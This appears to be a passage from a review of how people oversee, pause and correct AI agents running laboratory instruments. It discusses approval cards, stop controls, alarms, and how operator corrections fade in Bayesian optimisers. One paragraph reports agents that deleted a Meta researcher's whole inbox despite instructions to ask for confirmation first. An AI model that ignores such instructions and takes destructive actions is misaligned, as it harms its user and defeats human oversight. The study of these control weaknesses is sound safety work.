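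The design suited the work because approving each action individually would have added little. Every action drew 0.2 microlitres from a well and ran the same seven-minute separation. People had also finished the riskier chemistry before the agent measured the wells. They had added the oxidants by hand, left the plate to react for 16 hours and stopped the reactions.

Liu and colleagues logged the agent's 465 tool calls, and all 12 refusals and deferrals came in the first 52 minutes. None involved the limits the researcher had approved, because the agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed the approved number of injections. The log is therefore good evidence that the agent stayed within its limits, but weaker evidence that the software would have stopped it from exceeding them.

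The agent mostly responded sensibly to the refusals. When it tried to inject before the researcher had enabled execution, it received an error and posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. When another session was using the instrument, the agent resubmitted the wells one at a time.

The main benefit appeared during the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, when the agent submitted 13 wells. If each injection had needed approval, the work would have stopped at the first one until somebody answered. The drawback is that a poor choice of well or a misread result could have influenced many later choices before anyone checked. In this campaign, the researcher could still stop the agent, and a bad choice would have wasted only a few minutes and a tiny amount of sample. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for an agent that mixes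 reagents.

The approved limit of 20 injections also covered less than a reader of the approval screen might have assumed. The instrument ran 32 injections for the project, but 12 did not count towards the limit. The agent submitted 11 of these as single runs before the researcher approved the campaign, and the other was a solvent blank during method development. The switch that enables the agent also permits it to submit single injections outside a campaign, so turning it on is itself a broad approval, even though it looks like a power button.

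The researcher later raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 without going through the approval step, because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. The campaign used 20 injections, one for each of the 16 wells not yet measured and four for repeats. The original limit would have been enough, though nobody could have known in advance how many repeats the agent would need.

Researchers will often want to change a campaign after seeing the first results, and if the approval process doesn't let them, they will work around it. An amendment screen could show the old and new values side by side, require a reason, and keep the old limit in force until an authorised person agrees. It should also show the resources the change would use, such as instrument time. Ten more injections would occupy the instrument for up to two and a half hours at the 15 minutes per injection that Liu and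 colleagues assumed in their simulations.

The software checks in this campaign covered operations, not chemistry, so the researcher did not have to judge whether the reactions were safe before clicking to approve. If a future version of the agent also prepares the reactions, one click would approve a similar plate of 24 reactions, and someone would need to assess each mixture first.

### What an approval screen must show

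The Toronto system presents its request as a card in the conversation, with buttons to approve or deny it. If the researcher denies it, the plan remains a draft, and the agent can revise it and ask again. The card sets out the limits of the campaign, and each one calls for a different check:

| Item to approve | What the researcher needs to check |
|---|---|
| Objective | Whether the agent's wording matches what they asked for |
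| Metric | Whether the measured quantity is the one that matters |
| Permitted wells | Whether the list is complete and includes nothing that the agent should leave alone |
| Instrument method | Whether it suits these samples, since the agent can't change it later |
| Injection volume | Whether enough sample remains for repeats |
| Maximum number of injections | Which injections count, and how long they will take |

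The objective and the metric need the most careful reading. The agent writes the objective from the researcher's message, so a misunderstanding can end up on the card and look official. A reasonable-sounding objective such as "find the conditions that convert the most starting material" would have favoured the two bleach-based oxidant systems, whose best wells gave only about 7–8% as much dye as the best permanganate well. Checking the wells, methods and volumes would not have caught the mistake.

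The software tests the instrument method before the card appears, so the researcher doesn't spend time on a method that can't run. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025), which describes a platform for scientific agents, separates checks of format and constraints from checks of scientific consistency and experimental feasibility. It makes sense for software to finish the format and constraint checks before a person has to do anything. The operator can then concentrate on whether the experiment is worth doing and safe.

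A card for an agent that carries out reactions would need to include more than the Toronto card does. It should list the hazards of each mixture, the largest quantity involved, and any irreversible steps. It should also list the assumptions the agent made about anything the request didn't specify, because an operator can easily approve an assumption by accident when it is hidden in a long protocol. The card should state when the agent will check with the operator again. If the operator has approved an earlier version, the card should mark what has changed.

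The card should also show the order and speed of additions. In the ethanol example, a plan that adds all the catalyst at once and a plan that feeds in a reagent slowly could have the same target temperature and total quantities. A card that showed only those numbers would look identical for both, although one of them could overheat within seconds.

### Automatic checks before the human review

A person reviewing a plan has fewer errors to find if a program can remove the obvious ones first. In *AutoLabs* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues tested this with their system, which translates a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. The system can check the protocols it writes in two ways. Guided self-checks go through a list of known mistakes, such as using the wrong set of vials. In unguided self-checks, a model looks for any mistake in the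 whole protocol and corrects it, up to five times. A person then reviews the result before the robot runs it.

The team compared 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, ranging from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed synthesis across several plates. Each configuration ran ten times. The team checked the generated steps and the amount of each chemical in each vial against a reference protocol that an expert had written for each experiment.

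Guided checks improved the steps. Unguided checks improved the amounts more, cutting the error by 37% in the weakest configuration and by more than half in the others. They also introduced unnecessary steps, mostly by splitting one addition of water into several. The unguided checks used a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, so some of the improvement probably came from the better model rather than the lack of a checklist. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are well behind current ones, so error rates may have fallen since, but a model that checks its own protocol can still repeat its misunderstanding.

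Even a reliable calculation needs review, because the agent can give it the wrong input. AutoLabs, for example, has a tool that works out the concentration of a solution from its name. For an experiment with 28% ammonia solution, the agent entered only "ammonia", so the tool used the wrong concentration. A reviewer who saw that trusted code had produced the result might well have accepted it.

Panapitiya and colleagues also tested how people's answers affect the agent's protocols. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the agent's questions and were told not to correct its mistakes unprompted. For the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting protocols were less accurate than when every question got the same reply, which told the agent to use its best judgement. This complicates the lesson from EOS. Asking a question helps when the person answering knows the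 answer, but a vague or mistaken reply can be worse than no reply.

An engineer with deep knowledge of the robot did much better, improving both the steps and the amounts in most experiments. But the engineer didn't notice that stirring commands were missing from one experiment, or that caps and stirring rates were assigned to the wrong plate in another. In the timed synthesis, the engineer also overlooked an extra delay that, according to R&D World, disabled the timing. The study had only one expert, so it can't show how common such oversights are. The team suggests that they are easy to make when a reviewer is concentrating on the chemicals.

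Several of these errors were omissions, which are particularly hard to see on an approval screen because there is nothing there to question. The agents also left things out. About half the generated protocols omitted the final step of cooling a heated plate to 25 °C when the request didn't mention it, compared with almost none when it did. Software could check for such omissions by requiring an entry for stirring, capping and final temperature in every heated step. The card could then print "Stirring: none" where the agent had left stirring out, so the operator could notice the omission.

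## Correcting, pausing and stopping a run

Once a run starts, the operator has to notice faults and choose interventions that do less damage than the faults would. Published accounts mostly describe the controls for this rather than test them, and most of the figures come from the teams or companies that built the systems.

### What the operator watches and can change

In the Toronto system, a strip above the conversation shows the state of the campaign, the injections used and remaining, the wells finished, running or failed, and what the instrument is currently doing. Another panel shows instrument readings, such as vacuum and solvent and waste levels. Liu and colleagues built the progress display from the campaign's records, the instrument's queue and the log of tool calls, so an operator can find out where an injection is without relying on the agent's summary.

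These indicators show whether the machine is working, but a working machine can still produce meaningless data. The Toronto chemists therefore added an internal standard, a fixed amount of a known compound, to every well. If its signal is weak, the injection probably failed, even if the rest of the data look interesting. In the simulated campaigns, the agent had instructions to reject any injection whose standard signal fell below a set value, retry the well once and then exclude it, and an operator can watch the same signal.

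The changes an operator can make depend on the agent. With a Bayesian optimiser, the operator can mostly change the permitted ranges, the objective and the weight given to uncertainty (κ). Changing κ affects only the next choice, but changing the objective means rescoring every result so far. With a language model, the operator can also explain in words what is wrong.

### An advisor that asks for a change of strategy

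Somebody who watches a campaign for days can easily miss a slow decline in performance. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI advisor" used with Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, in work on polymers that conduct both ions and electrons. The advisor analyses results as they arrive. If performance declines, it prompts the researchers to consider switching the search strategy or redefining the range of designs, and they decide whether to act.

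*“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, from the University of Chicago's engineering school, reports as the main result that the new material's mixed conducting performance was 150% higher than that of materials made with the previous leading technique. The advisor also identified deposition speed as an important factor, and according to 01net's *Argonne-led AI “Adviser” Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials*, investigating that speed more broadly led to further gains.

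The 150% figure doesn't isolate what the researchers contributed. It compares a new material with materials from an earlier technique, so the gain could come from the robot, the search algorithm, the advisor's analysis or the researchers' decisions. Separating these would require running the same number of experiments on the same robot in three ways: with a fixed strategy, with software applying the advisor's suggestions automatically, and with researchers making the decisions. Jie Xu, one of the lead researchers, argues that AI makes poor decisions when it has few data points and that experienced researchers do better, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the 150% figure.

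An operator who receives such a prompt also has to work out why performance fell. In this example with invented numbers, the operator repeats one reference recipe in every batch of ten experiments:

| Experiments | Best new yield | Yield of the reference recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| 11–20 | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| 21–30 | 63% | 55% | 8 |
| 31–40 | 59% | 51% | 8 |

The best new yield has fallen from 66% to 59%, but the reference recipe's yield has also fallen by 7 percentage points, and the agent's best choices still beat it by 8. The cause is therefore more likely to be a catalyst losing activity or a pump delivering too little than a failing strategy. Changing the strategy would waste experiments, so the operator should pause the run and check both.

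### From a message to a manual takeover

The mildest intervention is a message, which is sometimes enough. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, from elmerdata.ai, describes a case at the biotechnology company Genentech in which Claude was running a protein measurement and bubbles in a thick solution caused an error. Claude retried in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers told it that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run.

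A message only works if the agent acts on it. Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had agents on her computer that deleted her entire inbox, despite instructions to pause and ask for confirmation first. She had to run to the machine. The same workflow had worked well for weeks in a test inbox. The case involved e-mail, but a laboratory agent can also ignore a message, just as it can ignore a limit in its prompt, so an operator shouldn't rely on a message when a delay could cause harm.

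Changing the plan is a stronger correction because it alters what the software will accept, but the operator also needs to know what happens to steps already waiting. The Toronto instrument's queue holds up to 20 runs of 15 minutes each, so a full queue is five hours of work chosen under the old plan. All of it may still run unless the change also clears the queue.

The operator also needs to know whether the agent can change the plan by itself. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent measured how a dye's signal changed with concentration and judged the curve too poor to use. It discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and accepted the second result, all without human input, as the team had designed it to do. elmerdata.ai points out that judging a measurement, using up a fresh plate and changing an experimental setting are separate permissions. Granting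 all three was reasonable with a harmless dye but would be reckless with the last of a patient's sample.

A pause holds back further steps. In Toronto, the researcher can switch off agent execution at any time, and the change takes effect before the agent's next action that would alter anything. Pausing did little harm there because the chemists had already stopped the reactions. If a reaction is still going, a pause changes the experiment. For example, a reaction meant to run for 16 hours will run for 19 if the next step is delayed by three. The system should record the delay with the result, or the optimiser will attribute the effect of the extra time to the recipe.

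Beyond a pause, the meaning of "stop" depends on the system. The Toronto controls work as follows:

| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution switched off | The agent's next action that would change something | Anything already under way |
| Stop | The agent's current turn | An injection already running, and the campaign unless the researcher abandons it |
| Emergency stop | New submissions, and the automatic messages that start the agent's next turn | An injection already running |

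Neither Stop nor the emergency stop interrupts an injection that is already running. That is sensible for a seven-minute measurement of a tiny sample, but the same behaviour in a heater could be disastrous.

The Stop control may also halt the agent only briefly. After each injection, a background program still sends the agent a message to continue, because only the emergency stop freezes those messages. If a researcher pressed Stop during an injection and went home, the agent would presumably start again a few minutes later, unless the researcher had also abandoned the campaign. Restarting the agent's software wouldn't end the campaign either, because Liu and colleagues designed the loop to continue after restarts.

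Nobody used either control during the campaign, so we know only how they were designed to work. Liu and colleagues have also not tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume or abort.

A red emergency button on the equipment itself, by contrast, usually interrupts the machine whatever the software is doing. Operators should find out which kind of button they have before the run, preferably by pressing it with nothing hazardous loaded.

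The strongest intervention is a manual takeover, in which a person operates the instrument directly. The main danger is that the person and the agent both send commands. The Toronto system prevents this by letting only one session control the instrument at a time. After the last injection of the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure two failed wells again. The agent submitted a measurement for one of them, and the software rejected it because somebody was running the instrument from the manufacturer's program.

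### Why stopping everything can be dangerous

Some experiments are only safe while part of the equipment keeps running. Suppose that the ethanol reaction from the earlier sections runs at 60 °C, and that a pump feeds in one reagent slowly while a cooler removes the heat. The numbers are again invented. If the whole charge of reagent reacted with no cooling, the mixture would warm by 150 °C. At the moment when somebody stops the run, a fraction $f$ of the charge is in the vessel but has not reacted yet. If the cooler stops too, the temperature can rise to

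$$T = 60 + 150f$$

With 20% of the charge still unreacted, that is 90 °C, well above the 78 °C limit. If the operator stops only the feed and the heater, the cooler can keep removing heat while the remaining reagent reacts.

By the same equation, $f$ must not exceed 18/150, or 12%, for the mixture to stay at or below 78 °C without cooling. Feeding the reagent slowly enough to keep the unreacted fraction below that limit, with some margin, would make even a power cut survivable, provided the warmer mixture doesn't start to decompose.

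The stirrer should also keep running. Without it, the reagent can collect in one part of the vessel and react suddenly when somebody switches the stirrer back on. The response written earlier for this reaction, "stop all pumps, keep stirring and cooling", contradicts itself if a pump circulates the coolant, so the rule should specify the feed pump instead of "all pumps".

A stop command should therefore put each device into a chosen safe state, which may not be "off". Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, built a small example for qPCR, a method that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. An agent monitors the curve of accumulated DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the system ends the reaction and holds the instrument at 4 °C, according to elmerdata.ai. In Anthropic's shorter description, the agent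 watches the curve and halts the procedure at the right moment, with no mention of the researcher's decision.

### Alarms and handover at night

At A-Lab in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of starting material can halt the robots overnight. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

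This works when the fault can wait and the operator can fix it by sending a command. A camera doesn't help much if someone has to fix the problem by hand. When a system at Tetsuwan Scientific detected bubbles in a reagent tube, its recovery procedure included two Slack messages, one asking a person to carry the sealed plate to a centrifuge and another asking them to carry it back. AutoDNA also needed people to intervene after equipment failures. A laboratory that runs unattended at night still needs somebody who can reach the equipment, and the remote operator needs to know who that is.

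An alarm also cannot protect against a hazard that develops faster than a person can respond. In the ethanol example, the heater can raise the liquid from 60 °C to 78 °C in three minutes, and a graduate student may need longer than that to wake up and find a laptop. An automatic response therefore has to make the equipment safe first. The alarm can then call someone to decide what to do next.

Someone who is asleep can miss a Slack message as easily as an e-mail. A repeating phone call that goes to a second person if nobody accepts it within a few minutes would probably be more reliable. The alarm system can also fail silently, and people may then take the lack of alarms to mean that the run is safe. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a device sends at regular intervals. If the signal stops arriving, a separate system can raise the alarm. The service on the Toronto instrument's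 computer includes heartbeats.

The person who answers the alarm then needs to understand the situation quickly. In Toronto, the automatic message to the agent contains little more than the name of the well, the location of the new file and an instruction to continue. That is enough for the agent, because the software reloads the saved state of the campaign at every turn. A person woken at two in the morning has no such record in their head, so the message has to supply it. An invented handover message for the ethanol reaction might contain the following:

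| What the operator needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Last safety event | At 02:14 the liquid reached 72 °C, and the interlock switched off the heater and the feed |
| Present state | 74 °C at 02:20, rising by 0.3 °C per minute; stirrer and cooler on |
| Actions already tried | Cooler set to maximum at 02:16, with no effect so far |
| Measurements | Coolant flow is at 40% of normal |
| Agent's interpretation | Possibly a blocked coolant line |
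| Time left | About 13 minutes before the liquid reaches 78 °C |
| Decision needed | Whether to connect the backup cooler, which requires somebody in the room |
| Who is in control | The agent is locked out; the safety officer gets a call at 02:23 if nobody accepts |

The time left may be the most useful entry. An operator who lives 20 minutes away can use it to decide whether to drive in or phone somebody in the building. The list of actions already tried prevents the kind of repetition that made the bubbles worse at Genentech.

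The message should list the measurements separately from the agent's interpretation, because the interpretation may be wrong. In QuEra's trial, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, according to noze. If the message gave only the agent's diagnosis of a blocked line, the operator might look for a blockage when the problem was a failing coolant pump.

### Running unattended at QuEra

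The QuEra trial also provides the most detailed account of an agent working unattended within limits that people had set. QuEra's quantum computers control atoms with lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. When vibration or a change in temperature shifts a laser too far from its frequency, the machine stops until somebody restores the "lock". A laser can also appear locked at the wrong frequency, so the recovery has to include a check against an absolute wavelength reference. Recovery takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and at night the expert used to have to drive to the laboratory first.

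Four specialists had written a recovery script for a laser by hand. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze. QuEra then gave Claude the same problem on a dedicated test system with roughly $0.7 million of hardware. One instance of Claude proposed a change to the script, another wrote it, another ran it on the laser, and another read the log and decided what to change. This cycle ran hundreds of times overnight with nobody present, while limits, interlocks and emergency stops operated at the hardware level.

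QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports 100 timed trials of each of seven kinds of deliberate disturbance. The new program restored the correct frequency in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), taking 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the simpler faults and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. In the other five trials it correctly reported that it had not succeeded, and QuEra traced all five to one condition of the test equipment. During the pilot, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without anyone causing it, and it recovered every time. That is encouraging, but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

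The 99.3% figure measures a fixed program that Claude wrote. No language model took part in the 700 trials, and none makes decisions when the program runs. An operator can read such a program in advance and expect the same steps every time. The figure therefore supports letting an agent develop a recovery procedure under supervision, but it is weak evidence for letting an agent improvise one at night.

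QuEra's tuning work is better evidence about an agent that stays in control, because Claude was still choosing the settings. Claude adjusted 12 interdependent feedback settings to reduce the laser's noise. Whenever a candidate setting made the laser lose its lock, the system detected this and went back. None of the roughly 12,500 evaluations made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. With the final settings, the lock held for about 19 hours unattended. At the earlier rate of 1.6 drops per hour, it would have dropped about 30 times in that period.

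According to QuEra's press release (2026), engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof of success. For the overnight runs, they presumably did this review by reading the logs afterwards. Evgeny Ostroumov, the team's laser expert, caught the agent more than once before it put effort into ideas that looked right but weren't.

All these figures come from QuEra or its partner Anthropic, and they describe a test system rather than a customer's machine. Mistakes were also unusually easy to recover from, because a bad setting used up no sample, the system could reverse it, and an instrument could confirm within seconds whether the laser was back at the right frequency.

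## Turning a correction into a lasting constraint

When an operator refuses a dangerous step, the refusal blocks it only that once. How the system stores the correction determines whether the agent proposes the step again. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulated optimisation problems. The rest comes from a working microscope and a pipetting robot that handled coloured water.

Suppose an agent testing oxidants on a plate proposes adding acetic acid to a well that contains bleach, and the chemist replies, "That mixture is unsafe." The chemist is right, because acid releases chlorine gas from bleach, but hasn't said whether the problem is acetic acid, any acid, this concentration or the bleach itself. How the correction is stored determines which of these the agent treats as the problem, often without anybody noticing.

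| Form | How far it generalises | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | As far as the model interprets it | Until the conversation ends or gets too long | The agent in the next session never receives it |
| Stored memory | As far as the model interprets it, in later runs too | Until somebody deletes or overwrites it | The agent doesn't retrieve it, or retrieves it and proposes the mixture anyway |
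| Explicit rule | Exactly as far as its wording | Until somebody changes it | The wording is too narrow or too broad |
| Labelled example | To conditions that the model treats as similar | As long as it stays in the data, although later results can outweigh it | A high expected yield makes up for the risk |
| Preference | To options that the model treats as similar | In some methods, its influence shrinks with every experiment | The optimiser returns to the mixture |
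| Further training | Unpredictably | Until the laboratory changes models | Nobody can inspect it or cleanly remove it |

### Messages, memories and rules

The advice about bubbles at Genentech was a chat message and lasted for the rest of one run. The system has to save a lesson to carry it into the next run. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, the VERID team tested such a memory. An agent had to work out what was in several unknown dye mixtures from camera images, using one plate and a limited number of pipette tips. It added concentrated dye, which overloaded the camera's red channel, in small volumes that were hard to pipette accurately. The agent wrote limits for both problems into a list of lessons, and its successor started the next challenge with that list. The error score fell from 307 to 58, where zero is perfect.

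A second pair of agents, which had to plan the whole experiment in one go, did slightly worse with inherited lessons (162) than without them (142). Each challenge had its own mixtures, and some dyes are much harder to tell apart than others, so these two comparisons can't show how much the lessons helped. The agents had written the lessons themselves. An operator's warning about acid and bleach could go into the same kind of memory, but like a limit in a prompt, it wouldn't block any action.

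An explicit rule can prevent a repeat of an error if someone has found the right cause. In another VERID experiment, the agent diluted four dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration. For three of the dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. The operator watched a side-view video and saw the pipette tips working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected, with some tips pressed against the floor. The agent then kept the tips at least 1.5 mm above the bottom and changed how it mixed, and the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. If the operator had accepted the agent's explanation, the lasting rule would probably have been to mix for longer, which would have left the tips at the bottom of the wells.

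The 1.5 mm clearance went into that protocol. To protect other protocols, somebody would have to add it to the rules in VERID's simulation, where the chemist's correction could go too. The wording matters, because a rule against "acetic acid with bleach" lets citric acid through. Broadening it to "acids with bleach" may still miss a bottle labelled "sodium hypochlorite", and it doesn't cover ammonia, which also makes toxic gas with bleach.

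VERID also has an archive for expert corrections. Scientists can replay a run with each line of code matched to the video and the contents of each well, then attach notes about what went wrong. This preserves practical knowledge that people rarely write down, along with the evidence for it. The team leaves it to future work to extract lessons from archived runs automatically and measure whether they improve later campaigns, so the archive is currently stronger evidence of what experts knew than of how an agent will behave.

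The notes could eventually help train a model. A model trained on many such corrections might refuse to mix bleach with an acid that doesn't appear in any of them. It might also start refusing harmless buffers, and nobody could tell which ones by reading the model's parameters. A laboratory that rents its model may be unable to train it, and one that does train its model may have to start again when the next version comes out. Training may well produce better plans, but a safety limit has to be in a form that somebody can read and test.

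### Labels for a feasibility model

With Bayesian optimisation, the chemist's correction can become a data point. In a follow-up to the method for known limits, Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, deal with limits that nobody knows in advance, such as which molecules will turn out to be impossible to make. They fit two models. One predicts the result of each experiment, as usual. The other is a classifier, which learns from labels of "feasible" and "infeasible". It gives each possible experiment $x$ a hidden score $g(x)$ and converts the score into a probability:

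$$p(x) = s(g(x))$$

where $s$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A label also affects the probability at nearby settings. How far this effect extends depends largely on the model's length scale, which *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes as the distance over which two points count as similar in the model. An "unsafe" label at 80 °C also lowers the probability at 70 °C if the length scale is long, but barely affects 78 °C if it is very short. For chemicals, distance depends on how the software describes them. If acetic acid and citric acid are just two names in a list, a label on one may have little effect on the model's predictions for the other.

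The optimiser also needs a measure of how promising an experiment is. A common one is expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ f(x) - y_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the unknown result and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the best result so far. Expected improvement is therefore the average amount by which the experiment would beat the current best, counting every worse result as zero. One way to include feasibility is to multiply the two numbers:

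$$a(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\cdot p(x)$$

In the following invented example, $p(x)$ is the probability that an experiment is safe.

| Experiment | Expected improvement | Probability of safety | Product | At least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.70 | **5.6** | No |
| B | 5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | **Yes** |

Multiplying selects A, which has a 30% chance of being unsafe according to the model, and would still select it until its probability of safety fell below 4.9/8, or about 0.61. This is a reasonable trade if "unsafe" only means a wasted well, because the larger gain makes up for the occasional loss, but a terrible one if it means chlorine gas.

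The alternative is to apply a threshold first and compare only the experiments that pass:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x:\ p(x)\,\ge\,0.95} \mathrm{EI}(x)$$

This excludes A, however high its expected improvement is, and selects B. But a threshold of 0.95 is far too low for a serious hazard. If the agent ran 50 experiments like B, each with an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe experiment would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. A few dozen training labels are too few to justify the confidence that a threshold of 0.9999 would require.

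*Anubis* acknowledges this limitation, stating that its method assumes violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". Under that assumption, strategies that balanced risk and reward produced more valid experiments on average than simpler methods, and found the best option at least as fast, in test problems based on published studies of perovskite materials and cancer drugs. When only a small part of the search space was infeasible, the simpler methods could do about as well.

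The assumption matters because the classifier learns from failures. A chemist can make unstable perovskites to learn which ones fall apart, but nobody should release chlorine to learn how much is dangerous. The search may also move towards the limit of what is safe. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that the best design lay on the boundary between feasible and infeasible in all the real-world benchmark problems it analysed. SafeOpt, a safe exploration method, avoids deliberate failures by starting from a setting already known to be safe, but its protection also depends on the model of the constraint, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out. The chemist's refusal is valuable here because it gives the classifier an "unsafe" label without an accident.

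Each label also needs one consistent meaning. Wakabayashi and Otsuka put peeling films, failed analyses, missing numbers and unsafe operation in one category, for which they recommend methods that account for failures and constraints. That grouping is reasonable in a review, but a single label for all four is too broad for training a classifier. If a needle draws up no liquid and the software records "infeasible", the model learns to avoid a good recipe. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns that this teaches the optimiser "the wrong boundary". Chen and colleagues list unreliable feasibility models among the most frequent causes of failure in self-driving laboratories. Separate labels for "unsafe", "could not make it", "measurement failed" and "poor result" would avoid at least this source of error.

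Even with good labels, the boundary can move. One version of the Anubis method treats the classifier's current estimate as a known limit and redraws it after every experiment. If several mixtures similar to the refused one run without trouble, the classifier may raise the probability of safety for their neighbours above 0.95. The agent can then try those neighbours, even though no person decided to loosen the limit.

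### Choosing between proposed experiments

An operator can also give feedback by choosing which experiment to run next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2024), the software offered a small set of promising but clearly different experiments, always including the one that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have run. Six postgraduate chemical engineers used the method on two simulated processes, a coiled reactor and a culture of cyanobacteria. On average they found good designs faster than the optimiser alone, although with the cyanobacteria much of the gain came from the starting experiments they had picked themselves.

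The participants' comments are more relevant to safety than the averages. One wished for a way to tell the software that none of the options was good. Another chose an option they expected to be bad, because that was the only way to stop the software from recommending it. The software learned only from experiments that were run, so it could keep recommending an option that everyone avoided.

In a simulation, that takes some computing time. In a laboratory, it would reward the operator for running the experiment they least want to run. Savage and del Rio Chanona deliberately left out negative feedback because it could make the optimiser discard a region that contains the best design. This is a good reason to be careful with feedback like "I don't like it", but it doesn't apply to "it makes chlorine gas", because then the operator wants the region discarded.

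Other designs give the operator more ways to object. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a loop in which the expert can reject every candidate and propose another. This protects the next experiment, but the same candidates can return unless the system saves the rejection and its reason. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, the expert can mark whole regions as good or bad, which makes the intended scope clearer than rejecting a single point.

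*A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (Biswas, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, run on a working atomic force microscope, that lets an operator vote on measured curves. Each upvote moves the search target towards that curve, and the microscope then searches the sample for places that give similar curves. In tests on stored data, the operator voted on ten curves and the software used the resulting target for another 200 measurements, so a few votes can shape a long run. A downvote, however, leaves the target unchanged and rules nothing out. That suits a search for interesting curves, but a system with only upvotes and downvotes of this kind cannot store a prohibition.

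### Preferences that fade

People often find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on one. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, built a method called CoExBO around this. The expert first compares pairs of options, choosing which of the two is more likely to be the best. A preference model learns from these choices and estimates how often each option would beat the others. In each round, the software proposes two experiments, one from the ordinary optimiser and one that also uses the preference model, and explains both. The expert picks one, the laboratory runs it, and the software updates both the optimiser's model and the preference model. Adachi and colleagues report faster progress than eight other methods on lithium-ion battery design problems.

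*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for experiments in which lasers compress a pellet of fusion fuel. Its method, HL-MBO, also learns from earlier related tasks, because a facility may fire only five to ten shots a day on a few days a year. The team tested HL-MBO with human experts and a physics simulator, which they altered between tasks to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Two physicists compared 100 pairs of laser settings in about an hour, and two experts then chose between the proposed shots. HL-MBO found the best setting in four simulated shots, compared with nine for the other methods.

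Both methods reduce the expert's influence over time. HL-MBO combines the two models' predictions as a weighted average:

$$\mu(x) = w_\pi\,\mu_\pi(x) + (1 - w_\pi)\,\mu_S(x)$$

$$w_\pi = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma t^2 + \sigma_\pi^2(x)/\sigma_S^2(x)}$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi^2$ are the preference model's prediction and uncertainty, $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the surrogate model's, $t$ is the experiment number, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the expert's influence fades. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$. Because $t$ is squared, the weight $w_\pi$ eventually falls towards zero whatever the expert said.

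Suppose the chemist's warning about acid and bleach went into such a system as a preference. In this invented example, the surrogate model predicts an 80% yield for the refused mixture, while the preference model predicts 20%. Both predict 60% for a harmless alternative. All uncertainties equal 1 and, for simplicity, only $t$ changes.

| Experiment | Weight of the chemist's preference | Combined prediction, refused mixture | Combined prediction, alternative |
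|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 51% | **60%** |
| 3 | 0.34 | 59% | **60%** |
| 4 | 0.28 | **63%** | 60% |
| 10 | 0.08 | **75%** | 60% |

The preference keeps the refused mixture in second place for three experiments, but the mixture ranks first again from the fourth. It would be proposed even sooner than the table suggests, because one of the two proposals ignores the preference model. That proposal would be the refused mixture from the first experiment, and both proposals would be from the fourth. HL-MBO's published algorithm then has the expert choose between them.

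The fading is deliberate, because it provides the "no-harm" guarantee that both papers offer. Harm here means a worse search. If an expert gives bad advice, even deliberately, the method will eventually perform about as well as it would have without the expert. The paper on HL-MBO calls $\gamma$ a "safety mechanism", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for protection against physical harm, but the mathematics doesn't cover physical harm. The guarantee also concerns the long run, so it is of limited use on a day with ten shots. It works against an operator who sets a prohibition, because it ensures that the prohibition will stop having any effect.

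HL-MBO is unsuitable for storing hazards for another reason. To save the physicists' time, it collects their feedback only on regions they already consider promising, but the later search may leave those regions. It can therefore reach conditions that were left out of the feedback because the experts disliked them so much.

These methods are reasonable for their intended purpose, because a chemist's hunch about the best oxidant should lose influence as data come in. Adachi and colleagues list hard constraints separately from other ways of using human knowledge. An operator needs to know in which of these ways a button uses their input, and a button marked "unsafe" should never feed a preference model.

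### Revising a constraint

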